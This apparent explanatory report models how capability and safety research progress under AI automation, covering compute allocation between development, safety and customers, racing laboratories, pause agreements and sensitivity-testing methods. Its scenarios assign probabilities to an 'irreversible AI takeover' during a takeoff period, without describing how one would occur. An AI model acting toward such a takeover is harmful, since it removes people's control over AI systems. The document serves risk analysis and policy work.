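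The effect on risk depends on how much protection that work provides. In this example, safety technology starts at a level of 1 and, without the surge, gains 0.1 a year, as the ideas production function implies for a constant workforce with β_b = 1. Each capability step, meaning a year's progress at the pace before the surge, carries a risk of 1 percent divided by the safety level. By the end of the 32 steps, safety reaches 4.2 without the surge but only 2.0 with it.

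The table shows the chance of a catastrophe during these 32 steps. State risk here comes from other sources, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, and stays constant.

| State risk per year | No surge (32 years) | Surge, λ_b = 0.5 (1 year) | Surge, λ_b = 0.75 (1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 19.8% | 13.4% |
| 0.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| 0.25% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0.5% | 26.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |

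When λ is equal in both fields, the surge leaves step risk unchanged and removes nearly all the state risk. When safety has the lower λ, the surge raises step risk by about half, and it reduces total risk only if state risk is above 0.25 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent in their simulation, based on a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, the surge raises total risk in this hypothetical world.

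*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the same rule in general terms: delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to raise it otherwise. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the world's state risk before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, so he considered fast progress in computer hardware mostly undesirable.

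### Would slowing capability research help?

Another option is to let safety research surge while holding capability research back. If capability research runs at 10 times its old pace instead of 32 times, each step comes with as much safety progress as before the surge. The 32 steps then take 3.2 years, and at a state risk of 0.25 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 20 to 14 percent.

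The safest pace in this example is still slower. It is about 1.2 times the old pace if state risk is 0.1 percent a year, 2.1 times if it is 0.25 percent and 5.5 times if it is 1 percent. So the capability growth rate that minimises risk is positive, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but far below the rate the surge makes possible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it poses. His co-author Thomas Larsen proposed developing superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the example, ten years would be the best time to take over the 32 steps if state risk were about 0.5 percent a year. The proposal works only if safety research keeps its extra workers while capability research slows down. If safety research needs the newest AI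 systems, delaying those systems slows safety research too.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Ageing then counts as a very large state risk, because superintelligence might cure it. For many parameter values, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly to advanced AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching soon, and that only rates in between justify a longer delay.

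For example, suppose that launching today has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of waiting is as bad as a 1 percent chance of one. If safety research halves the launch risk every month, the best delay is about seven months. If it halves the risk every three years, the best delay is between six and seven years, and if it takes 14 years to halve the risk, waiting isn't worthwhile. Making safety research less productive can therefore lengthen the best delay or eliminate it.

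### Can capability explode while safety stays finite?

The gap between the two fields is widest when capability research explodes. The following result comes directly from the ideas production functions. AI does all capability research on fixed hardware and a share f_b of safety research, where the number of human researchers stays the same. Tasks in safety research combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a and b as constants,

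growth rate of A = a · A^(λ_a − β_a)

growth rate of B = b · A^(f_b·λ_b) / B^(β_b)

Capability explodes if λ_a is greater than β_a. Dividing the equation for B by the equation for A removes time and gives the safety progress that comes with each 1 percent of capability progress:

(b/a) · A^(f_b·λ_b − (λ_a − β_a)) / B^(β_b)

If the exponent on A is negative, each doubling of capability adds less to B^(β_b) than the one before, by a constant proportion. The additions form a geometric series with a finite sum. Safety technology therefore stays finite at the date when capability reaches infinity if

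f_b·λ_b < λ_a − β_a

As long as β_b is above 0, its size affects how high safety technology gets but not whether it stays finite. If AI fully automates both fields and their parameters are equal, the condition becomes λ < λ − β, which is impossible when β is positive, so this outcome requires the sectors to differ in some way.

With λ_a = 1, λ_b = 0.5 and f_b = 1, safety stays finite if β_a = 0.4, because λ_a − β_a is then 0.6, which is above 0.5. If β_a = 0.6, the difference is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so safety reaches infinity too. In the table, β_b equals β_a, and both technologies start at 1 with the same growth rate.

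| Capability (A) | Safety if λ_b = 1 | Safety if λ_b = 0.5, β = 0.4 | Safety if λ_b = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (5 doublings) | 32 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,024 (10 doublings) | 1,024 | 16 | 26 |
| about 1 million (20 doublings) | about 1 million | 32 | 135 |
| Infinity | Infinity | 56 | Infinity |

Some physical limit will end the process before capability reaches infinity, so the relevant rows are those above the last, which show how far safety falls behind over a limited range. After ten doublings, halving λ_b lowers safety technology by a factor of 40 to 66, while being on one side of the threshold rather than the other changes it by a factor of less than two.

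Step risk follows the same pattern. If each doubling of capability carries a risk of 1 percent divided by the safety level, the risk from the first ten doublings totals 1.4 percent with equal parameters. With λ_b = 0.5, it totals 2.3 percent when β is 0.4 and 2.2 percent when β is 0.6. If the doublings went on forever, the total would grow without limit when β is 0.4 but level off at 2.4 percent when β is 0.6. This difference appears very slowly. After 20 doublings, the total for β = 0.4 takes nearly 50 more to rise by another percentage point.

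An explosion lowers state risk, even with no safety progress. For example, a hazard rate that starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises as A^0.4 is 16 times as high after ten doublings of capability. If capability doubled once a year, state risk over those doublings would add up to 5.4 percent. If capability starts at that pace but explodes with β_a = 0.4, the ten doublings take 2.4 years and state risk adds up to 0.5 percent. An explosion with weak safety research is therefore dangerous mainly because of step risk.

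Safety can also stay finite without a lower λ_b. If the fields share the same λ and β but AI does only a share f_b of safety research, safety stays finite when f_b < 1 − 1/r. With Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 for AI software, that threshold is 28 percent. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another (an elasticity below 1), any fixed share of work that needs people caps safety research, and safety stays finite whatever its λ.

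### What if better AI also makes safety easier?

So far, capability progress has helped safety research only by supplying more AI labour. Direct spillovers, such as better tools, multiply the growth rate of safety technology by A^p, so safety stays finite only if

f_b·λ_b + p < λ_a − β_a

With p = 0.1, each doubling of capability speeds up safety research by an extra 7 percent. In the case with β = 0.4, this is enough to reverse the result. Safety technology then reaches 28 after ten doublings of capability, instead of 16. With p = 0.3 it reaches about 130, still far below capability's 1,024.

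Better tools don't solve the problem in the hundredfold surge, because researchers have the same tools at any given level of capability with or without the surge. Each step in capability therefore still comes with a third as much safety progress as before.

The surge does less harm if capability research produces safety as a by-product. For example, a model that understands instructions better may make fewer dangerous mistakes without separate safety work. If half of the safety progress in the surge example came from capability research, each capability step would still bring 66 percent as much safety progress as before. The surge would then raise step risk from 13.4 to 15.8 percent instead of 19.8 percent, and it would reduce total risk whenever state risk was above about 0.09 percent a year, which is just below Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for today.

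Nobody has measured these spillovers, and they could also be negative. With p = −0.2, safety stays finite even in the case with β = 0.6. Growiec and Prettner find that accelerating growth raises the hazard rate in a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk.

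## How do models divide a laboratory's computing power between development and safety?

The most detailed model of this choice, by the economist Li Gan, supports giving safety research much more computing power early on. That power should usually come from what is used to serve customers, but some should also come from capability research if a delay would harm customers little. In one scenario, this reallocation lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The scenario is based on judgements about risk, and no one has measured how productive safety research is.

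*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start, a laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. If these shares stay the same, the period lasts 18 months.

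### Two kinds of research

Let F be the level of capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. K is total computing power and x is the share that goes to capability research. Capability then improves at the pace

dF/dt = constant · 10^F · √(x·K)

The square root means that λ is 0.5 for capability research. The factor 10^F means that the AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start, on the same hardware.

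Safety knowledge, which Gan writes as S, follows a different equation:

dS/dt = σ · [½ + ½ · √(s/0.05)]

Here s is safety's share of computing power, and σ is 0.086 a month. The hazard rate is proportional to e^(−S), so at the usual 5 percent share, each month of research lowers the hazard rate at every later capability level by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power.

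Neither K nor F appears in the safety equation, so safety research gains nothing from a larger stock of chips or from more capable AI.

| Change | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| The field's own share of computing power doubles | +41% | +21% |
| Total computing power doubles, with the same shares | +41% | no change |
| AI improves from the start to the end of the period | 10 times | no change |

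Over the 18 months, capability research becomes 28 times as fast while safety research continues at its original pace. If the capability equation still held after that, F would reach infinity about five weeks later, while S would still be finite.

The model also makes a favorable assumption about safety research. Each month removes the same percentage of the hazard, however much researchers already know, which corresponds to β = 0.

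Gan also tests a version in which the half of safety learning that uses computing power speeds up with the square root of K. With the usual shares, removing only this part of the asymmetry lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 percent to 59 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation. It describes four ways to slow AI development:

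- pause improvements in the most capable models;
- require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research;
- let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- limit the risk each company may create, for example to 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

To illustrate the risk limit, the proposal supposes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The limit might reduce that chance to about 40 percent. The proposal gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain.

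To calculate σ from the same figures, Gan assumes that the 40 percent results from a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace, and finds the value of σ that would produce it. The productivity of safety research in the model therefore comes from a judgement about risk. Gan also runs a case in which the chance of a catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed and 10 percent with the pause.

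### Who should give up computing power?

In the model, a regulator minimises the chance of a catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

If the computing power for safety research comes from customers' share, AI develops on its original schedule. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each advance, but state risk also builds up for longer, and customers wait longer for better AI.

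The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing power into safety research when safety has 14.8 percent and customers have 35.2 percent. Total risk is 1.39 at full speed, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe. The whole takeoff period provides 31 units of services.

| Who gives up the computing power | Fall in total risk | Services lost | Fall in risk per unit of services |
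|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all its chips afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

A laboratory can take computing power for extra safety research from customers or from capability research. The better source depends on how the laboratory can use its capability research chips after the takeoff, when it no longer needs that research. If all of that computing power can go to customers, their share rises to 95 percent, so they lose a lot if the takeoff ends later. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose less from a delay. The two sources are equally good when the customer share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent. Above that, the extra computing power should come from customers, and below it, some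 should also come from capability research.

The threshold is sensitive to λ. If λ for capability research were 0.3 instead of 0.5, taking computing power away would delay development less. The threshold would rise to 98 percent, which is more than customers could ever receive, so capability research should always contribute computing power. With λ = 1, the threshold would fall to 41 percent, and the computing power should come from customers in both cases.

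Weak returns to safety computing also favour slowing capability research. If the square root in the safety equation were replaced by a power of 0.2, the threshold would rise to 95 percent, because extra chips would add less safety knowledge while extra time would help as much as before. If safety research is hard to divide among workers, as Yudkowsky claims, that is a reason to give it more time rather than more chips.

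This holds only if safety research is productive enough. If σ were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall to 38 percent, because the extra months would add danger without adding much knowledge.

Laboratories may also use their chips differently from Gan's starting case. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of computing power, it should contribute regardless of what happens after the takeoff. According to Anthropic's accounts, which Gan cites, at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research may be below 64 percent.

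### Why should safety research come early?

The timing of safety research matters as well as its total amount. In the table, capability research keeps its 50 percent share throughout, and customers lose the same 11.5 percent of services under every plan except the first.

| Safety's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe (75% scenario) | Chance of catastrophe (25% scenario) |
|---|---|---|
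| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| 25.8% for 12 months, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% by month 15 | 51% | 14% |

Early safety research protects against more of the danger still to come, three-quarters of which falls in the last three months. It also takes less away from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips at first and its AI is less useful. At this budget, letting the regulator also slow capability research would lower the chance of a catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

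These probabilities assume that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the state risk of the final AI system persisted and fell only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of a catastrophe would be 99 percent even under a plan that gave 14.5 percent of computing power to safety.

Growth models such as Jones's and Aschenbrenner's give the opposite timing, with safety's share rising as people get richer. In Gan's model, safety computing falls relative to customer computing by at least 10 percent a month, as long as neither share is at a limit. Gan gives three reasons for the difference:

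- Gan's limit on lost services gives each unit of service the same weight at every date, however rich customers become.
- Gan's danger ends with the takeoff, so safety knowledge has less and less left to protect. In the growth models, the danger can continue indefinitely.
- Safety learning depends on the share of computing power. As the number of chips grows, a 10 percent share costs customers more services but produces no more safety knowledge.

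Only the last of these comes from the difference between the two kinds of research. If safety learning rose with the square root of total computing power, the effect of more chips would cancel out. With Gan's other numbers, safety's share would still fall relative to customers' share, but more slowly.

The two kinds of model also cover very different periods. A society could spend a growing share of its income on safety over a century while a laboratory did most of its safety research in the first year of a takeoff. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the cases considered, but this finding concerns how much society should spend, not the order in which a laboratory should do its work.

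### What if safety research is less productive than expected?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who makes two promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The hazard rate must never exceed 0.049 a month for three companies together, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Four steps show when the regulator can't keep both promises:

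1. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final AI system would be 57 times the limit. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times.
2. Using all computing power for safety would increase its share 20-fold but make learning only 2.7 times as fast.
3. At that pace, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The regulator has 30 months: 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's estimate, even 30 months is too short.

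The true minimum may be higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for development. Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the estimate. Under this policy, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. After that year it has four times as many chips, so capability research needs only an eighth of them, and safety research gets the rest.

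At 69 percent productivity, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of their services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as estimated, a version with 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

A low λ for safety research could make the two promises incompatible even if Gan's estimate of σ is right. If λ is 0.2 instead of 0.5 (a square root), using all computing power for safety makes learning only 1.4 times as fast, so the research takes at least 33 months. The promises become incompatible once λ drops below about 0.25.

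The policy also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later AI. If half of that knowledge stopped applying by the end of the takeoff, the policy would need higher productivity than estimated.

Rules that fix the shares of computing power keep development on a known schedule but leave the risk uncertain. Gan tests a rule that gives capability research 7.7 percent of computing power and safety research 25 percent, which lengthens the takeoff to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the longer takeoff adds state risk.

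The AI Futures Project would rather slow development late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main case, by contrast, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, when it lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. That remains the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early safety knowledge also stops applying, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Whether to wait therefore depends both on how much AI speeds up safety research and on how well safety knowledge carries over to later AI.

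### What if safety research also makes AI more capable?

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which makes it hard to enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety. It proposes that companies publish nearly all the code and results they produce with the computing power assigned to safety. A company that used this computing power for capability research would then fund all of that research but share the benefits with its competitors.

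*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests how much this overlap matters when the regulator must choose fixed shares in advance. Gan considers 13 versions of safety research, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from a larger stock of chips, whether it advances capability, and whether danger continues after the takeoff.

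Gan then has the regulator choose the shares with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the largest regret across all versions. Regret is the chance of a catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the lowest chance that a regulator who knew the true version could have achieved with fixed shares. For example, if the chosen shares lead to a 58 percent chance and the best fixed shares would have led to 53 percent, the regret is 5 percentage points.

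If customers can use all the chips after the takeoff, the best choice at the 11.5 percent budget is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the regret is practically zero. Regret can be low even when the risk is high. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, the chance of a catastrophe is 97 percent, but the regulator could not have chosen better shares by knowing this in advance.

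In the other three versions, each unit of safety computing also adds a fifth as much to capability as a unit of capability research does. The worst regret then rises to 5.9 percentage points. This overlap offsets some of the delay when capability research loses computing power, so customers lose fewer services. A regulator who knew about the overlap could put more computing power into safety within the same limits.

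So at this budget, a regulator choosing between fixed shares would gain more from learning whether the overlap exists than from learning how productive safety research is. But Gan's test leaves out rules that change over time, and the level of risk still depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

### What if laboratories race?

A laboratory that competes with others may not choose the shares that minimise risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm chooses once, so safety knowledge does not build up over time, unlike in Gan's model. The model also has no customers to provide extra computing power, so a firm can increase safety only by reducing speed.

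They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety (UChicago Harris, 2026).

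Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a race between three laboratories to the takeoff model. Each laboratory gains from finishing first but counts only part of the danger it creates. In the race, they complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 4 percent. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would reduce that chance only to 54 percent.

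The two models differ on how much one cautious firm can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partially, so a common rule reduces risk much more than one firm's commitment does.

Growth in computing power also makes an agreed pause between two countries harder to sustain, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). The longer the pause lasts, the more chips each country has and the faster it could secretly overtake the other. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or about 25 months if they also commit to extra safety research that each can verify.

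## How is sensitivity to research productivity tested?

Modellers test sensitivity by changing a model's parameters or equations and checking whether its conclusions change. When an outcome switches at a threshold, the most informative test is to calculate that threshold. Modellers can then draw plausible values at random to see how often they fall on each side of it. Published exercises on AI growth have used both methods, and one gives hardware and software research separate parameters. None of the four exercises compared below includes a separate safety sector, so they can't be used to test the effect of slower safety research.

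### Calculating the boundary

The condition for explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' four-sector model is a sum of four terms, so its boundary can be calculated with simple algebra. If AI does only software research, the threshold for the automated share is 1/r_S. At r_S = 1, the value that Davidson and colleagues use, the threshold is 100 percent. At 1.2 and 1.8, the ends of Ho and Whitfill's range for software, it falls to 83 and 56 percent. At 0.8, the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so automating software research alone cannot cause explosive growth.

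A boundary can also depend on two uncertain parameters. With 20 percent automation in every sector, growth explodes whenever r_S + r_H exceeds 3.47. Davidson and colleagues use values of 1 and 5, which sum to 6, so either estimate could be quite wrong without changing the outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues use this method to find how much each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must raise AI research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. With r = 1, each point must therefore raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent.

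They get r = 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but the estimates they list for yearly algorithmic progress in leading models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold. Growth in research effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, while OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how the break-even value changes with these growth rates.

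| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort doubles each year | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 11.6% | 18.4% | 23.3% |
| 3-fold | 9.7% | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 3.5-fold | 8.5% | 13.5% | 17.0% |
| 10-fold | 4.6% | 7.3% | 9.3% |

At 9 percent per point, acceleration would already sustain itself in three of the twelve cases and come close to doing so in two more. The conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore depends on r as well as on the 9 percent figure.

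All twelve cases assume that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capabilities as much as a 1 percent increase in computing power for training. As evidence against this assumption, Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms seem to have improved faster for large models than for small ones.

A boundary shows which values would change the outcome, but not how likely those values are or how soon the outcome would occur. The boundary is also hard to calculate for models with many parts, whose equations often have no simple solution.

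### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest alternative is to change one parameter, hold the rest fixed and rerun the model. The table shows the results for the four-sector condition, using values from the studies discussed earlier and three other values for comparison: a hardware r of 1, a hardware r of 7 and a doubled r for general research.

| Change | Threshold if AI does the same share everywhere | Threshold if AI does only software research |
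|---|---|---|
| None (r is 1 for software, 5 for hardware, 0.32 for general research) | 13.3% | 100% |
| Software r = 0.8 | 13.6% | never |
| Software r = 1.2 | 12.9% | 83% |
| Software r = 1.8 | 12.0% | 56% |
| Hardware r = 7 | 10.5% | 100% |
| Hardware r = 2.6 | 19.5% | 100% |
| Hardware r = 1 | 28.3% | 100% |
| General research r = 0.64 | 12.4% | 100% |

The most important parameter depends on where automation happens. If automation is even across sectors, the hardware estimate matters most, and varying the software estimate across its whole range changes the threshold by less than two percentage points. If AI companies automate their own software research first, only the software estimate affects the outcome.

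This method can miss the effect of combined errors. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in every sector. Lowering hardware's r to 2.6 leaves the sum at 1.03, just above the threshold of 1. Lowering software's r to 0.8 leaves it at 1.47. Growth still explodes after either change alone, but making both changes lowers the sum to 0.99, and growth no longer explodes.

*GATE* lets users test this sensitivity on a website. Hardware and software research have separate values of λ and β, and the forecast updates as users change them. Users can also load presets that set parameters to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values.

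However, the 95th percentile bundle does not produce the 95th percentile of the results. Two independent parameters both fall in their top 5 percent only once in 400 draws on average, and each additional parameter makes the combination far rarer. The bundles are useful as extreme cases, but they give little indication of how likely those cases are.

### Varying the gap between sectors

In the two-sector risk model with fixed shares, the hazard rate falls in the long run if ε/ψ is below (1 + κr_b)/(1 + κr_a), where r_a is the return to consumption or capability research and r_b is the return to safety research. The table gives this boundary for κ = 1. Of the returns shown, 0.32 is the estimate for the whole economy and 1.4 is Chan and colleagues' estimate for AI software.

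| | r_a = 0.32 | r_a = 0.7 | r_a = 1.4 | r_a = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_b = 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| r_b = 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| r_b = 1.4 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| r_b = 2.8 | 2.88 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

If ε/ψ is 0.8, risk rises in the six cells with values below 0.8. In all six, safety research is less productive than the other sector.

A test shows how research productivity affects whether risk rises or falls only if it varies r_a and r_b separately. When a model uses a single r for both sectors, the boundary is always 1, so a modeller could try every value from 0.32 to 2.8 and wrongly conclude that research productivity has no effect.

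The errors needed to change the outcome are also smaller when both values are wrong. Suppose both are thought to be 1.4 and ε/ψ is 0.8. Risk would rise if r_b alone were as low as 0.92 or r_a alone were as high as 2.0, but it would also rise if r_b were 1.15 and r_a were 1.7.

An error in κ also affects the results. Halving κ brings every value off the diagonal closer to 1. For example, the boundary for r_a = 2.8 and r_b = 1.4 moves from 0.63 to 0.71.

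### Drawing parameters at random

A Monte Carlo analysis, such as Tadepalli's with 200,000 random draws, varies all the uncertain parameters together, so it can find combinations of values that the one-at-a-time method misses.

The next table shows the results a very large number of draws would produce for the four-sector condition. Software's r is drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.8. The two right-hand columns use different ranges for hardware.

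| Tasks done by AI in every sector | Chance of an explosion, hardware r from 2.6 to 7 | Chance of an explosion, hardware r from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 12% | 34% | 25% |
| 15% | 72% | 53% |
| 20% | over 99% | 81% |

The percentages measure the modeller's uncertainty, and they are reliable only if the ranges are. At 20 percent automation, for example, extending the hardware range down to 1 gives a conclusion that had been nearly certain a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

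Modellers can check this by repeating the analysis with other ranges. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 draws for the Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of AI development. It also reports a second set of draws with a more aggressive assumption about how much computing power AI would need to automate all productive tasks.

Davidson and Houlden also use random draws in their simulations of a software intelligence explosion. To estimate how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, one of the simulation's parameters, they interviewed people about possible efficiency gains beyond the level of the human brain, then asked reviewers to check the results. When a reader questioned the range, one of the two researchers agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider and that the simulations should give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

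A higher limit affects how far an explosion goes much more than how long it takes. With Chan and colleagues' values, nine doublings of software efficiency take 17 months. If the limit were 30 doublings away, the explosion would last less than two months longer, but the final software would be about two million times as efficient as with a limit of nine doublings.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) models software progress differently, by separating coding from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. Once AI has taken over the coding, further gains in coding help less and less because the laboratory has too little computing power for experiments. In the model's fastest runs, better research taste alone makes each doubling of capabilities quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve fast enough to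 outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, much as simpler models require r to be above 1.

The runs range from a takeoff lasting months to an explosion that stalls until the laboratory gets more chips. With one forecaster's parameters, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of cases and within three years in 43 percent. Some parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

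### Why λ and β should not be drawn independently

Random draws can give misleading results when two parameters are linked. For example, the growth data that Forethought and others use to estimate r determine only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values.

GATE's range for r depends heavily on how research input is measured. For hardware, the GATE paper cites an estimated r of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. But GATE measures research input in dollars, and assumes that 1 percent more spending buys between 0.25 and 1 percent more research labour. This widens the plausible range for r to about 1.1 to 7.1 in dollar terms.

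But users can set λ for hardware anywhere from 0.0625 to 1 and β from 0.01 to 1, which allows an r between 0.06 and 100. If someone drew both at random, with each doubling within a range equally likely, about 60 percent of the draws would have an r outside the plausible range, and about 30 percent would have an r below 1. A study using such draws would find that hardware often falls below the threshold, even though the data do not support this.

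The solution is to draw r and λ, then calculate β as λ/r. Every draw then fits the evidence on r, while λ, which affects how fast software improves, can still vary. On fixed hardware, with r = 1.4 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software reaches infinity after about five years if λ is 0.4 and about two and a half years if λ is 0.8.

### Why averages mislead near a threshold

Averages can hide a switch between two kinds of outcome. Take the earlier risk example, with fixed shares, r_a = 2, ε = 0.4, ψ = 0.5, a workforce growing by 1 percent a year, and a hazard rate that starts at 0.1 percent a year. Suppose r_b is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

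| r_b | Long-run change in the hazard rate | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | falls 0.30% a year | 72% |
| 1 | rises 0.20% a year | 0% |
| 1.5 (the average) | falls 0.05% a year | 14% |

There is an even chance that risk will grow without limit, so the true chance of survival is half of 72 percent, or 36 percent. In a single run of the model with the average r_b, the chance of survival is only 14 percent, yet risk slowly fades.

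Averaging the results instead of the parameters would give the correct 36 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show that survival depends on which value of r_b is right. The average would also be 36 percent if survival had a 36 percent chance under both values, and then there would be much less reason to measure r_b.

If even one run in a thousand never reaches superintelligence, the average time to reach it is infinite. Leaving out those runs makes the average finite, but then it describes only the runs that reach superintelligence. It is clearer to report how often each kind of outcome occurs, then give the range of dates or sizes within each kind.

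### Measuring interactions

Variance-based measures, often called Sobol indices, divide the variance of a model's results among its uncertain parameters. Each parameter's contribution is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if its true value became known. Any variance left after adding up these contributions comes from interactions between parameters.

For example, suppose that in the same risk model, r_a and r_b are each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and ε/ψ is 0.8.

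| r_a | r_b | Boundary | Long-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | falls |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | falls |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | falls |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | rises |

Risk rises in one case out of four. If falling risk counts as 0 and rising risk as 1, the variance is 3/16. Learning either r_a or r_b alone would remove a third of it. The remaining third comes from their interaction, because risk rises only when capability research is productive and safety research is not.

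The one-at-a-time method could miss this. Risk falls when r_a = 1 and r_b = 2. It still falls if only r_a rises to 2 or only r_b drops to 1, but it rises if both change.

Variance shares depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, just as Monte Carlo probabilities do. If r_b were known to be 2, risk would fall for any value of r_a, so r_a's share would be zero. The usual method also assumes that the parameters are independent, which is another reason to work with r and λ instead of λ and β.

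The calculation also takes many runs. With ten parameters, the standard design needs twelve runs per sample, or 120,000 runs for 10,000 samples. This is quick with a formula but slow with a model that has to search for the best investment plan in each run.

### Changing the equations

All the methods described so far explore only what a model's equations allow. GATE, for example, fixes productivity growth outside AI in advance. Its developers explain that letting AI speed up this growth would often make economic growth explosive, which their method for finding the best investment plan can't easily handle. As a result, no choice of parameters in GATE can show the effect of automating general research.

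Explosive cases can also disappear for technical reasons. GATE may fail to find a solution at extreme parameter values and return an error. Discarding these errors when sampling parameters at random might exclude the cases with the fastest growth.

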